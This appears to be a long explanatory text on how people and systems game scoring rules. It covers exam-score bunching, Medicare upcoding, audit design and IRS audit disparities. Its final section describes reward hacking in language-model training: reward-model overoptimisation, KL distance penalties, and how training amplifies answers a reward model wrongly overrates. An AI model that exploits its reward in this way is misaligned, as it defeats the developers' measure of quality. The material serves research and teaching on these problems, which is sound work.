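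An AI can agree with a person about most captions and still misdirect many bonuses. Suppose that each chooses the best 30 of 100 captions to receive bonuses, and that they agree about 84 of the 100. Of the other 16, eight were chosen only by the AI and eight only by the person, so more than a quarter of the AI's bonuses go to captions the person rejected. Two graders who each chose 30 captions at random would agree about roughly 58.

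Human graders also disagree with each other. In the caption experiment, only two of the three graduate students gave higher average grades to the ChatGPT group. A useful check therefore measures how well an ordinary human grader does on the same task. Hudde and Taflinger's *A Golden Era for Open-Ended Questions?* does this by comparing both language models and student assistants with answers that researchers had coded themselves.

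The sample should include texts from people who were trying to earn the bonus, because texts from an unpaid pilot won't contain much gaming. The researcher should also compare the graders separately within each experimental group. If a model makes the same errors in both groups, it mostly adds noise, but if it undervalues something that one group does more often, it can create or hide a difference between them. In the caption experiment, the model undervalued length, which was enough to reverse the sign of the result.

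### Paying on a sample that people grade

Researchers who don't trust a model to set the bonuses can have people grade a random sample of the work. In the caption experiment, the software could have drawn two of each person's 20 captions after the task and paid $10 for each one that a human grader placed in the top 30%. The expected bonus would still be $6 per person. Since participants wouldn't know which captions counted, they would have the same reason to work on all of them.

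At the rate Almog and colleagues paid, one person could grade these 416 captions for about $216, compared with $2,160 for the full set of captions. The $216 is more than ChatGPT would cost but far less than the participants earn. The researcher could also truthfully tell every participant that a person will decide their bonus, and still use an AI to grade the remaining captions for analysis.

However, pay then depends more on luck. If each caption has an independent 30% chance of success, 49% of participants would earn no bonus, whereas almost everyone would earn something if all 20 captions counted. Drawing five captions at $4 each would reduce the share who earn no bonus to 17% but raise the cost of one human grader to about $540.

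Another option is to base most bonuses on the AI's grades but replace them with human grades for a random subset. This keeps pay steadier and discourages gaming, since a trick that fools only the AI might not earn a bonus. It may not fully restore the motivation of writing for a person, though. In Goergen and colleagues' study, promising that a human would make the final decision only about halved the effect of AI assessment.

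## Detecting gaming from data

With only records of features and scores, a designer can tell that people responded to a rule, but not whether they gamed it or improved. To distinguish the two, the designer also needs a measure of the quality the rule is supposed to predict. Researchers who pay for essays can have people re-mark a sample to check whether high scores reflect good work, but lenders and government agencies often have less evidence of quality.

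Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, give an example of a rejected loan applicant who needs one more point. Overstating assets costs the applicant 0.2, and earning a credential costs 0.6. The applicant overstates assets if the lender rarely checks, and earns the credential if it checks often enough. The score rises by one point in both cases.

### Bunching just above a cutoff

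People who respond to a cutoff tend to stop once they reach it, so unusually many score just above it and unusually few just below. A designer can look for this pattern, called bunching, using only a list of scores.

Suppose everyone with a score of 60 or more gets a scholarship. The designer draws a smooth curve through the counts well away from the cutoff and uses it to estimate how many people would normally score close to 60:

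| Score | People observed | People expected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40–44 | 583 | 580 | +3 |
| 45–49 | 556 | 560 | −4 |
| 50–54 | 470 | 530 | −60 |
| 55–59 | 290 | 490 | −200 |
| 60–64 | 690 | 440 | +250 |
| 65–69 | 384 | 380 | +4 |
| 70–74 | 312 | 315 | −3 |

There are 260 people missing below the cutoff and 250 extra people above it. The average, 255, is an estimate of how many people crossed the cutoff because of the reward. That is a quarter of the 1,020 who would have scored between 50 and 59. If people who expected to fail had stopped applying, the lower bands would be short of people but there would be no surplus above the cutoff. The designer can't tell which of the 690 people in the 60–64 band moved, so these counts don't justify punishing anyone.

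Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, found bunching in scores on the Regents exams, which students in New York have to pass to graduate from high school. The main cutoffs were 55 and 65, and teachers at each student's own school marked the exams. The researchers used essentially the method above to analyse 1.6 million exams from New York City between 2004 and 2010. They estimate that teachers pushed about 6% of the exams over a cutoff, including more than 40% of those that would otherwise have fallen just short.

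Several innocent explanations could produce a similar pattern, and Dee and colleagues checked them:

- The marking scale can create spikes. On one exam in 2004, two different raw marks both converted to a score of 77, so about twice as many students scored 77 as 76 or 78. The researchers corrected for this.
- Students who fail may retake an exam until they pass, so the researchers counted only first attempts.
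- Schools had to re-mark maths and science exams that scored from 60 to 64. Correcting honest mistakes would have lowered some scores and raised others to various levels, but in these subjects almost all the extra exams were at exactly 55 or 65.

Bunching can also come from improvement, if people study just hard enough to pass. That can't explain the New York results, because students didn't have the charts that convert marks into scores and so couldn't aim for exactly 65.

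The strongest evidence comes from what happened when the marking rules changed. After newspapers reported the pattern in 2011, the state told schools to stop re-marking exams that had narrowly failed. In 2012, some schools joined a trial in which teachers from other schools marked the exams at central locations, and by June 2013 all the city's high schools had central marking. The table shows the estimated share of exams near the 65 cutoff that teachers manipulated:

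| June exams | Schools in the 2012 trial | Other schools |
|---|---|---|
| 2010, before the changes | 73% | 62% |
| 2011, no re-marking | 17% | 13% |
| 2012, central marking in trial schools only | 0.4% | 12% |
| 2013, central marking everywhere | About 0% | About 0% |

Bunching doesn't show why people manipulate results. In an experiment that offered some schools bonuses partly for better exam results, teachers manipulated 41% of the exams near a cutoff at those schools and 44% at the others. Dee and colleagues suspect that many teachers wanted to spare students the consequences of narrowly failing. Having a score raised made students about 17 percentage points more likely to graduate, but about 10 points less likely to take the courses and exams for a more advanced diploma, apparently because some never learned the basics properly.

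The test is much less useful without a sharp cutoff that people know about. If the reward rises steadily with the score, there is no gap to find. If people know the cutoff only roughly, they stop at different scores and the bunch spreads out. Someone who can fake any score may also choose one well above the cutoff to avoid suspicion.

### Outcomes that no longer match the predictions

Once a lender learns who repaid, it can group borrowers by predicted risk and compare each group's default rate with the prediction. In the earlier example of a lender that rewards people for calling their mothers, this check would show callers defaulting more often than predicted.

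Predictions can also get worse for reasons unrelated to gaming. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) simulates changes with different causes and finds that they leave different traces in the data. For example, a change in how features lead to outcomes can make a model less accurate while the features themselves look the same as before. The lender in the example might see these patterns:

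| What happened | Number of callers | Defaults among callers | Defaults among non-callers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People called to get a loan, without becoming better borrowers | Rises | Rise | Little change |
| People called and became better borrowers | Rises | Little change | Little change |
| A recession began | Little change | Rise | Rise |
| A phone company made calls free | Rises | Rise | Little change |

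The lender can rule out a recession as the only cause by looking at non-callers. But free calls produce the same pattern in the data as gaming, because in both cases the new callers are no more reliable than they were before. Looking at customers of the same phone company who don't want a loan would help distinguish the two. If they also call more, the lender's rule probably isn't the main reason.

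Rejecting applicants can make a scoring rule look less predictive even if nobody has changed their behaviour. Once a lender accepts only people with high scores, its borrowers' scores are fairly similar, which usually lowers the correlation between scores and repayment. If the lender accepts people on their scores alone, it can avoid this problem by comparing default rates at the same score before and after the rule's launch.

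A strategy-robust rule needs a different benchmark because its weights deliberately differ from those that best fit the data collected under it. Its designer should check whether outcomes match what the model predicted for behaviour after launch.

Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, point out that standard methods for detecting drift don't show whether the model caused it. They propose temporarily replacing the model's decisions with an arbitrary pattern. For instance, a lender could approve everyone who makes fewer than 20 calls a week and reject everyone else, then reverse the rule after every 1,000 applicants. If people respond by copying the behaviour that gets approved, each group should grow while the lender is approving it.

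In simulations, the test detected weak responses better when more time passed between swaps. However, the false alarm rate was as high as 20% in some settings, even though Gower-Winter and colleagues had set the significance level at 1%. A real lender would also lose money on the arbitrary approvals. A positive result would show only that people respond to the decisions, and they might respond by improving rather than gaming.

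### A group with nothing to gain from the rule

A designer can separate the effect of a rule from outside changes by giving a randomly chosen group a reward that doesn't depend on the rule, as Björkegren and colleagues did in the control weeks of their Kenyan trial. Suppose applicants who face a lender's rule make 24 calls a week on average, while applicants with a guaranteed loan make 20. Free calls or a public holiday would affect both groups, so the difference of 4 calls estimates the response to the rule. A researcher who uses an AI grader could make the same comparison for how often people paste text.

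The groups need to be large enough to distinguish a response from chance. If the number of calls has a standard deviation of 15, the difference in average calls between two groups of 500 has a standard error of about 0.95, so a response of 4 calls would be easy to detect. The lender would need about 3,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a response of one call at the 5% significance level.

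The lender has to tell people which group they are in before it records their features. If it assigns the groups after everyone has applied, people with a guaranteed loan will already have prepared for the rule. People in the guaranteed group also have to believe the guarantee and that their behaviour now won't affect their next loan. If they copy friends who are trying to satisfy the rule, the comparison will understate how much people respond to it.

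To find out whether people gamed the classifier or improved, the lender can make loans on the same terms to random samples of both groups. Suppose the classifier predicts a 10% default rate for the guaranteed group and 7% for the group that faces the rule, and that the prediction for the guaranteed group is correct. If the group that faces the rule also defaults at 10%, the apparent improvement came entirely from gaming. If that group defaults at 7%, all of the improvement is real, and at 9%, a third of the improvement is real. The lender can't sample only people its rule would have accepted, because they were probably better borrowers to begin with.

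This comparison needs about 1,350 loans in each group to have an 80% chance of telling a 7% default rate from a 10% one, and about 13,500 in each to tell 9% from 10%. A researcher who pays for essays has an easier job, because people can re-mark the essays without knowing which group each essay came from.

### Comparing organisations that face the same rule

An agency that can't run such an experiment may still be able to compare organisations that face the same incentives. About 35 million Americans get Medicare, a public health insurance programme, through private insurers. The government pays these insurers more for patients with certain diagnoses, because sicker patients usually need more care. An insurer can therefore earn more by upcoding, which means reporting more illness than its patients have.

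MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a report from a commission that advises Congress, compares patients in private Medicare plans with similar people in traditional Medicare, where the government pays for care directly. It projects that the private plans' patients will have risk scores about 10% higher in 2026 because insurers record more diagnoses. The government reduces the scores by 5.9% to allow for this, but the remaining difference will cost about $22 billion. Buck's *MedPAC* (2026), a memo from a group that lobbies for the private plans, cites an analysis by the Medicare agency's leaders that puts the coding difference at only 1.5% to 2%.

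Even the higher estimate doesn't show how much insurers are cheating. Private insurers may record real conditions that doctors in traditional Medicare leave out, and MedPAC says the available data often can't distinguish this from fraud. In *Time-to-Event Estimation with Unreliably Reported Events in Medicare Health Plan Payment*, Enache and Rose (2026) try to correct for the missing diagnoses. They estimate how many are missing from how often a lasting condition recorded one year disappears from the records the next. They have tested this only on simulated patients so far, because researchers have no real data with the false diagnoses labelled.

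Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Gaming the System?*, try to rank organisations by their willingness to game, so that auditors know where to look first. In their model, a share d* of an insurer's patients truly have some condition. The insurer reports the share d that maximises

R(d) − λ·c(d − d*),

where R is the payment, c is the cost of exaggerating, and λ measures how much that cost deters this particular insurer. Insurers with a low λ game the most.

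In one of the paper's examples, the payment is equal to d and the cost is the square of the exaggeration, so each insurer reports d* + 1/(2λ). The table adds what each insurer would report if it had the other's patients:

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence, λ | 10 | 30 |
| Patients who have the condition | 5% | 12% |
| Patients reported to have it | 10% | 13.7% |
| Would report for A's patients | 10% | 6.7% |
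| Would report for B's patients | 17% | 13.7% |

Insurer A exaggerates three times as much as insurer B, and would report more illness than B for either group of patients. But B has sicker patients, so an auditor who looked only at the reported rates would investigate B first. Chang and colleagues prove that comparing insurers on the same patients ranks them correctly by how much they exaggerate, if the model's assumptions hold.

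To make this comparison, an auditor trains a model to predict each diagnosis from the patient's characteristics and the insurer's identity. The auditor then changes the insurer while keeping the patients the same, and measures how much the predicted diagnosis rate changes. Repeating this for every pair of insurers produces a ranking. The ranking doesn't show how much any insurer games, so even the insurer at the top may be exaggerating very little.

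The ranking depends on strong assumptions. All the insurers must face the same payments and the same basic costs of exaggerating. The data must include everything that makes one insurer's patients sicker than another's, and each insurer must have patients similar to those of the others. The hardest assumption to accept is that gaming explains all the remaining differences. An insurer that screens its patients carefully for diabetes will find more real cases, and the method will count them as gaming.

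Chang and colleagues first tested the method on data simulated for 20 organisations under these assumptions. When the organisations served very different populations, auditing the top seven in the ranking caught 86% of the five worst offenders on average, compared with 52% for a method that looks for unusual records. When the populations were alike, the two methods did about equally well.

The test on Medicare data provides much weaker evidence. Claims from private insurers weren't widely available, so the researchers ranked US states instead, using 37,893 patients in traditional Medicare. They compared how often patients in each state received a diabetes diagnosis in 2019, adjusting for 2018 diagnoses, age, sex and other recorded characteristics. States with more for-profit healthcare providers tended to rank higher for gaming, which fits earlier suspicions about upcoding. But the strongest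 of these correlations was only 0.29 (p = 0.036), and the researchers had compared the ranking with 104 state statistics, about five of which would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance.

### Checking whether a reported change is real

Several of the same researchers have since developed a way to estimate how many reports are false. The method in *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification* (Zapzalka, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that a real illness affects a patient's later health, while a false diagnosis doesn't.

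Suppose that a disease makes patients in traditional Medicare 20 percentage points more likely to die within a year than similar patients without it. At one private insurer, patients with the diagnosis are only 15 points more likely to die than similar patients without it. If the disease is equally deadly in both places, the share of false diagnoses is

(20 − 15)/20 = 25%.

True cases carry 20 points of extra risk and false ones carry none, so a mixture of three-quarters true cases and one-quarter false ones produces the 15 points. The full method also allows for the disease being more dangerous for some patients than others.

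Zapzalka and colleagues tested this on patients who had just switched from traditional Medicare to a private insurer. Their older records showed their previous health without any influence from the new insurer. For two diagnoses that increase payments, the estimated share of false reports was significantly above zero. For two diagnoses that don't affect payments, where insurers have no reason to lie, it was not significantly different from zero. The other methods they tried failed this check.

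The results could still overstate the number of false diagnoses. If a private insurer provides better treatment or finds milder cases by screening, fewer of its patients with real diagnoses will die, and the method will count some of those diagnoses as false. The check on unpaid diagnoses doesn't fully rule this out, because insurers have more reason to look for conditions that increase their payments. The method also assumes that traditional Medicare is free of gaming, whereas Chang and colleagues, in ranking states, assumed that healthcare providers there have a reason to exaggerate.

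The method works best for serious conditions, because the estimates become very imprecise when a disease has little effect on the outcome. Zapzalka and colleagues considered only diagnoses that raised the risk of death by more than 10 percentage points, which left out many milder conditions that an insurer could exaggerate.

A lender could use the same approach to estimate how many applicants lie about having a job, because only a real job helps people repay. In simulations of this case, the estimates stayed accurate no matter how many applicants had really found work. But the method detects only false reports. Borrowers who call their mothers to get a loan really do make the calls, so the lender would have to find out whether calling makes them more likely to repay.

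## Deterring gaming with audits and penalties

An applicant who invents a job to get a loan risks being caught, because the lender can call the employer. If the lender checks even some of these claims, lying becomes less attractive. Audits can therefore limit this kind of gaming without any change to the classifier.

### How often to check

Suppose a reward is worth 100 and gaming costs 40. Without audits, someone who can't get the reward honestly gains 60 by gaming. Now suppose the designer audits a randomly chosen share p of the people who pass. Gamers who get caught lose the reward and pay a penalty of 100, which leaves them 200 worse off than if they had got away with it. On average, gaming is then worth

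60 − 200p,

so it pays only if p is below 30%. For a reward R, a manipulation cost G and a penalty F, gaming pays only if

p < (R − G)/(R + F).

A larger penalty lowers the audit rate the designer needs, and missed detections raise it:

| Penalty | Audit rate needed if audits catch every gamer | If they catch half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | Impossible |
| 100 | 30% | 60% |
| 200 | 20% | 40% |
| 500 | 10% | 20% |
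| 1,100 | 5% | 10% |

If the penalty is 100 and audits detect fewer than 30% of the gamers audited, the designer can't deter gaming even by auditing everyone.

Audits can also penalise honest people. Suppose 10% of audits of honest recipients end in a wrongful finding. With a penalty of 100 and an audit rate of 30%, 3% of honest recipients lose 200 each. With a penalty of 1,100 and an audit rate of 5%, only 0.5% are penalised, but they lose 1,200 each. The average loss per honest recipient is 6 in both cases.

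These errors don't change the 30% figure for someone whose only alternative is to go without the reward, but they raise the audit rate needed to deter someone who could earn it honestly. If improving costs 50 and gaming saves only 10 of that, an audit rate of 5% cancels the saving when audits are always right. If audits catch half of the gamers and wrongly convict 10% of honest people, the rate has to be 12.5%. If audits convict gamers and honest people equally often, no audit rate cancels the saving.

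Deterrence depends on the audit rate people expect, so secret audits may catch gamers without deterring anyone. The designer also has to keep auditing after gaming has stopped, when the audits find almost nothing and look like a waste of money.

### Whom to check when audits are scarce

Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2020), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, study agencies that decide who gets help by scoring people partly on official records and partly on what they report about themselves, such as drug use in the case of a homelessness service. In the model, lying has no downside unless an audit exposes it, in which case the person loses the help and pays a fine. The agency publishes its scoring rule but can audit only a limited number of people. If it can't audit anyone, it can remove every reason to lie only by ignoring what people report.

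When everyone above a cutoff gets help, the agency's best policy is to randomly audit, with equal probability, everyone who passed and could have had a reason to lie. It skips people whose records show they would have passed whatever they said, and it always audits reports that are impossible given its records. Equal probabilities are best because every successful lie earns the same reward. If the agency checked one kind of claim less often, liars would make that claim.

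Honesty is then the best response if the chance of an audit is at least 1/(1 + c), where c is the fine divided by the value of the help. If the fine equals the value of the help, the agency has to audit half of the doubtful cases. If 300 people are above the cutoff and all of their cases are doubtful, that means 150 audits. If the records clear 100 of them, 200 doubtful cases remain and the agency needs 100 audits.

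When the number of places is fixed, the same fine also guarantees honesty if there are 50 audits for every 100 places. With fewer audits, the best policy is hard to find, because a lie may not beat the other applicants and so may not need checking. Estornell and colleagues prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard even with four applicants. Auditing the winners at random is a reasonable substitute. With 40 audits for 100 places, it leaves an incentive to lie that is at most 20% of the reward's value above the lowest possible.

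The cutoff version can also be NP-hard if it is hard to work out from someone's records whether they could have failed. It is even harder to calculate exactly how much incentive to lie remains, though the agency can estimate it by simulation.

When a bigger claim earns a bigger reward, it makes sense to audit bigger claims more often. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, consider a home exam in which students report their own scores and the teacher can retest some of them. In one version of their method, anyone who reports 50 or less gets 50 without a check. The teacher retests a student who reports a higher score t with probability (t − 50)/t, and gives anyone caught cheating a zero. The chance of a retest is about 17% for a report of 60, 37.5% for 80 and 50% for 100. A cheat who claims 80 gets it 62.5% of the time, so their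 average grade is 50, and every honest student is guaranteed at least that.

The teacher can lower the floor of 50 to make grades more accurate, but then has to retest more students. Meir and colleagues prove that no policy can improve on this trade-off if it keeps everyone honest, never punishes an honest student and never gives a grade below zero. The proof assumes that a retest reveals a student's true level. Real students have bad days, so a retest can be inaccurate. The paper's methods for noisy retests are more complicated and may not be the best possible.

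### Audits that favour improvement

*Incentivizing Recourse through Auditing in Strategic Classification*, a 2023 companion paper by Estornell, Chen and colleagues, covers the case where people can improve as well as lie. If a loan is worth 100, the fine is 100 and lying is free, someone who could qualify by improving at a cost of 40 will do so once the audit rate reaches 20%.

The lender's best policy is again to audit approved applications at random. The same policy suits a lender that cares only about profit and one that wants as many people as possible to improve, because lenders lose money on customers who lied but not on those who have improved.

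The lender can also spend part of its audit budget on reducing the cost of improving. Suppose it spends a fifth of the budget on financial advice that halves this cost. The audit rate falls from 20% to 16%, but improving is now worthwhile for people whose cost without the advice would be up to 64, rather than 40. If everyone values the loan equally, such spending helps whenever it cuts the cost of improving by a larger percentage than it cuts the audit budget.

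The researchers simulated these policies on four datasets, including records from the lender Lending Club. People paid the most in fines when audits and penalties were moderate, because weak audits caught few liars and few people lied when audits were strong. A designer who keeps the fines may therefore have a reason to keep audits and penalties below the level that would deter lying. The simulated applicants responded perfectly, and the researchers assumed the applicants' costs of improving, so a real lender can't use the results to determine how many audits count as moderate.

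### Choosing the classifier and the audits together

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti argue that most work on strategic classification overlooks the option of auditing an easily faked feature instead of giving it less weight. In their model, a lender chooses a linear classifier, a detection rate for each feature that people can fake, and a penalty up to a legal maximum.

In their example of the applicant who needs one more point, the loan is worth 1. Overstating assets costs 0.2, overstating income costs 0.3, and earning the credential costs 0.6. An applicant who is caught loses the loan and pays a penalty of 1, for a total loss of 2. With a detection rate of 5%, overstating assets costs 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3 on average, so the applicant does that. A rate of 20% on assets would raise this to 0.6, but the applicant would then overstate income instead. To make the credential at least as attractive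 as either lie, the lender also needs a rate of 15% on income.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti call the saving from faking a feature its rent, which is 0.4 for assets here. A person stops gaming when the detection rate multiplied by the loss from being caught at least equals the rent. The rent also depends on the classifier. If the lender halves the weight on assets, the applicant has to overstate them by twice as much, which costs 0.4, so the rent falls to 0.2 and a 10% detection rate is enough to deter gaming. A lender can therefore combine a somewhat lower weight with a moderate number of audits.

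They prove that if costs are linear and detection doesn't depend on the size of the lie, the classifier affects the audit problem only through these rents. This makes it easier to find a good combination of classifier and audits, but choosing the audits can still be NP-hard when applicants can fake several features and the lender has a fixed number of inspections. If the lender can buy inspections at a constant price and only wants to deter gaming, a fast algorithm can choose the audits.

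More auditing isn't always better in the model. Some people have little to lose if they get caught, and deterring them may not be worth the auditing it takes, so some remaining gaming doesn't mean the audits have failed. Once the detection rate is high enough to deter everyone, raising it further only produces more wrongful findings.

The best penalty for the lender may also differ from the best one for society. A lender that doesn't bear the harm of wrongful findings prefers the largest penalty allowed and few checks, because this is cheaper. But if a penalty of 1,200 does more than six times as much harm to an innocent person as a penalty of 200, smaller penalties and more checks are better for society.

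The paper has no data from real audits. In its simulations, auditing still helped when it sometimes penalised honest people. It stopped helping when even large lies escaped detection, or when faking a feature made people truly qualified.

### When auditing beats refitting

Auditing can help most when people differ in how easily they can game. In the earlier cutoff example with gaming costs of 5 or 10 a point, every cutoff led to at least ten mistakes among 200 applicants. Suppose the designer leaves the cutoff at 60, the score at which people are qualified, and can audit people to learn their natural scores. A low-cost person at 59 has the most to gain from gaming, because they can spend 5 to get 100. With a penalty of 100, auditing 48% of the people who pass deters this person and therefore everyone else. The designer carries out about 39 audits and makes no mistakes, and nobody spends anything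 on raising their score.

Auditing is also valuable when the designer can't respond to gaming by raising the threshold for acceptance. Suppose 40 of 100 applicants have a certificate that proves they are qualified, and the others can forge one at a cost of 40. Without audits, all 100 present a certificate, and the designer has to either accept the 60 unqualified applicants or reject the 40 qualified ones. With an audit rate of 30% and a penalty of 100, nobody gains by forging a certificate, so only the qualified applicants present one.

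Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that auditing can't add more than the value of the information in the fakeable features. In the Kenyan trial, it would have added too little to be worthwhile, because phone use barely predicted income. It would also have found nothing false, because participants really did send the extra texts. An auditor needs a true value to compare with the claim, and no record shows how many texts someone would have sent without the reward. When people game a rule by actually changing their behaviour, the designer has to refit the rule.

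Limits on penalties can also make auditing impractical. A homeless applicant can't pay a large fine, and if lying takes no money or effort and the only penalty is losing the help, the agency has to check every doubtful claim. The law often sets the penalty too. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of Virginia, where drivers who evade a toll have to pay it plus a fee of up to $100. At the maximum fee, a 5% chance of getting caught is enough to deter evasion of a $5 toll, but a $50 toll needs a 33% chance.

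### Who gets audited

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, selects most of its audits by predicting which returns contain errors. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for 2014. The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. *Tax Enforcement*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, cites an estimate that 78% of the disparity came from audits of people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supports workers on low and moderate incomes.

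Much of the gap among these claimants arose because the IRS's main model for them predicted overclaimed credits rather than all unpaid tax. The claimants who underreported the most tended to hide business income, and they were disproportionately not Black. Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers to simulate other policies. In these simulations, if the IRS had aimed to find as much unpaid tax as possible, it would have audited Black claimants less often than others. Each audit would have cost more, but the IRS would have found more unpaid tax. Black claimants overclaimed credits more on average, but the difference was too small to explain the whole gap.

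These audits can be hard on honest people. The IRS usually conducts them by post and often holds back the refund until they are over. If a claimant doesn't reply in time, the IRS generally disallows the claim, so people entitled to the credit can lose it if they can't find the right documents. Penalties also do little to deter people who don't know they are breaking a rule. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits* notes that many improper claims are honest mistakes about complicated rules.

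Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025), in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, estimate that an extra dollar spent auditing people with below-median incomes brings in $5, compared with more than $12 for the top 10% of earners. This gap exists even though the IRS can close an average audit of a credit claimant in five hours.

After the findings on race, the IRS cut the number of these audits, introduced a new scoring model in 2024 and began work on two others. *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, found that the IRS had still not set measurable goals for reducing the racial disparity. The IRS agreed to set such goals and to monitor the demographics of its audits every year.

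## AI agents trained to satisfy a learned score

The reward used to train a language model often comes from a reward model, which predicts which answers people will prefer. A developer can't fine the language model for gaming its reward, but can limit how far training changes its behaviour. Banks and tax agencies have no such control over the people they judge.

### From human preferences to a training reward

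To fit a reward model, the developer shows people pairs of answers to the same question and records which one they prefer. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and developers usually assume that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability

1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

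The developer then trains a language model to write answers that score highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that training on the score alone may exploit the reward model's errors. Developers therefore typically subtract a penalty and maximise

average score − c × KL,

where c is the weight of the penalty and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. To calculate it, the developer divides each answer's probability under the trained model by its probability under the starting model, takes the natural logarithm, and averages the results over the trained model's answers. If a model ends up always giving an answer that it used to give 1% of the time, the KL is log 100, or about 4.6.

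### How the true score rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurement of what happens when a developer optimises such a score too far, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Having people judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. They then optimised answers for a smaller model's score and checked them with the gold model. The smaller model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell.

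They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. Gao and colleagues defined the distance from the starting model as d = √KL, which for best-of-n sampling is the square root of log n − (n − 1)/n. These curves fitted the gold score R:

- Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
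- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The starting model has a score of 0. A higher α means optimisation brings larger gains, and a higher β means those gains wear off sooner. α and β both depend on the method and the reward model.

The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. This happens at d = α/(2β), where the score is α²/(4β). With α = 1 and β = 0.2, chosen here for illustration, the peak is at a distance of 2.5:

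| Answers to choose from, n | Distance, d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Choosing from only ten answers achieves 72% of the highest possible gain. Choosing from too many does little harm here, because the distance grows so slowly with n that the score would fall back to zero only at about 200 billion answers. Gao and colleagues worked out the form of this curve from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed it with 60,000.

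The reinforcement learning curve has a slope of α − β − β log d, so it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the score is βd. With α = 0.45 and β = 0.15, the peak is a score of 1.11 at a distance of 7.4. The peak's position is very sensitive to β. A developer who thought β was 0.12 would train to a distance of 15.6 and get a score of 0.59, about half the maximum.

Gao and colleagues suggest two main reasons why the gold score falls behind the reward model's score. If the reward model's score equals true quality plus independent random noise, optimisation selects partly for noise. When quality and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, only half of each point gained is an improvement in quality. This makes the gains smaller but can't turn them into losses. A decline requires another cause. For example, the reward model may have learned to prefer longer answers because they were better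 in its training examples. Once optimisation produces answers longer than any in those examples, extra length may stop helping or do harm.

Larger reward models had a lower β, so developers could optimise against them for longer. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion.

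The experiments used models from the older GPT-3 family, which Gao and colleagues considered too weak to manipulate a reward model actively. They warned that the curves might not hold for more capable systems. The gold model was also imperfect, and the experiments couldn't measure how far its preferences differed from what people actually want.

### How an agent differs from an applicant

The distance penalty acts as the manipulation cost, and perfect training would multiply each answer's starting probability by exp(r/c), then rescale the probabilities to sum to 1.

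Suppose 1% of a model's answers are padded with repetition, and the reward model wrongly scores them 3 points above the rest. With c = 1, training raises the share of padded answers to 17%. The share rises to 80% with c = 0.5, but only to 4% with c = 2.

However, this penalty depends only on how unusual an answer was before training. If 1% of the answers had been exceptionally clear and had scored 3 points higher, their share would also have risen to 17%. A lender can look for features that applicants can change more easily by improving than by gaming. A distance penalty doesn't distinguish between improvement and gaming, so only the score can favour improvement.

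The developer has some advantages over a lender. It chooses c, whereas a lender has to estimate people's costs and can rarely change them. The developer can also observe the starting model's behaviour at any time, without needing control weeks like those in the Kenyan trial.

Training searches through far more behaviours than a person could. A loan applicant may get a few decisions a year, while Gao and colleagues used a reward model to select from as many as 60,000 answers to one question. Keeping the scoring rule secret gives little protection, because the training process receives a score for every attempt. Best-of-n sampling does not change the language model at all, yet selection alone picks out the answers that the reward model overrates.

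### Distance penalties and early stopping

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a distance penalty raised the smaller reward model's score at a given distance but did not measurably change the gold score at that distance. The penalty made training settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping early would. They cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) likewise argues that the penalty limits the damage from a faulty reward without correcting the fault. It also notes that some recent large training runs have succeeded without a penalty. According to *PIRA* (2025), limits on distance reduce reward hacking but often prevent a model from learning as much as it could.

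A developer who wants to stop training when quality peaks cannot identify that point from the reward model's score, because the score keeps rising after quality has begun to fall. The developer could instead ask people to judge a sample of answers from each stage of training.

The amount of preference data also affects how far training should go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. In their theoretical model, the average gain in quality is at most

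σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the largest KL allowed, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of quality, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K is larger than the logarithm, raising it further can't raise this limit, and the developer risks over-optimising. Ten times as many comparisons justify raising K by only about 2.3. In best-of-n sampling, that means choosing from about ten times as many answers.

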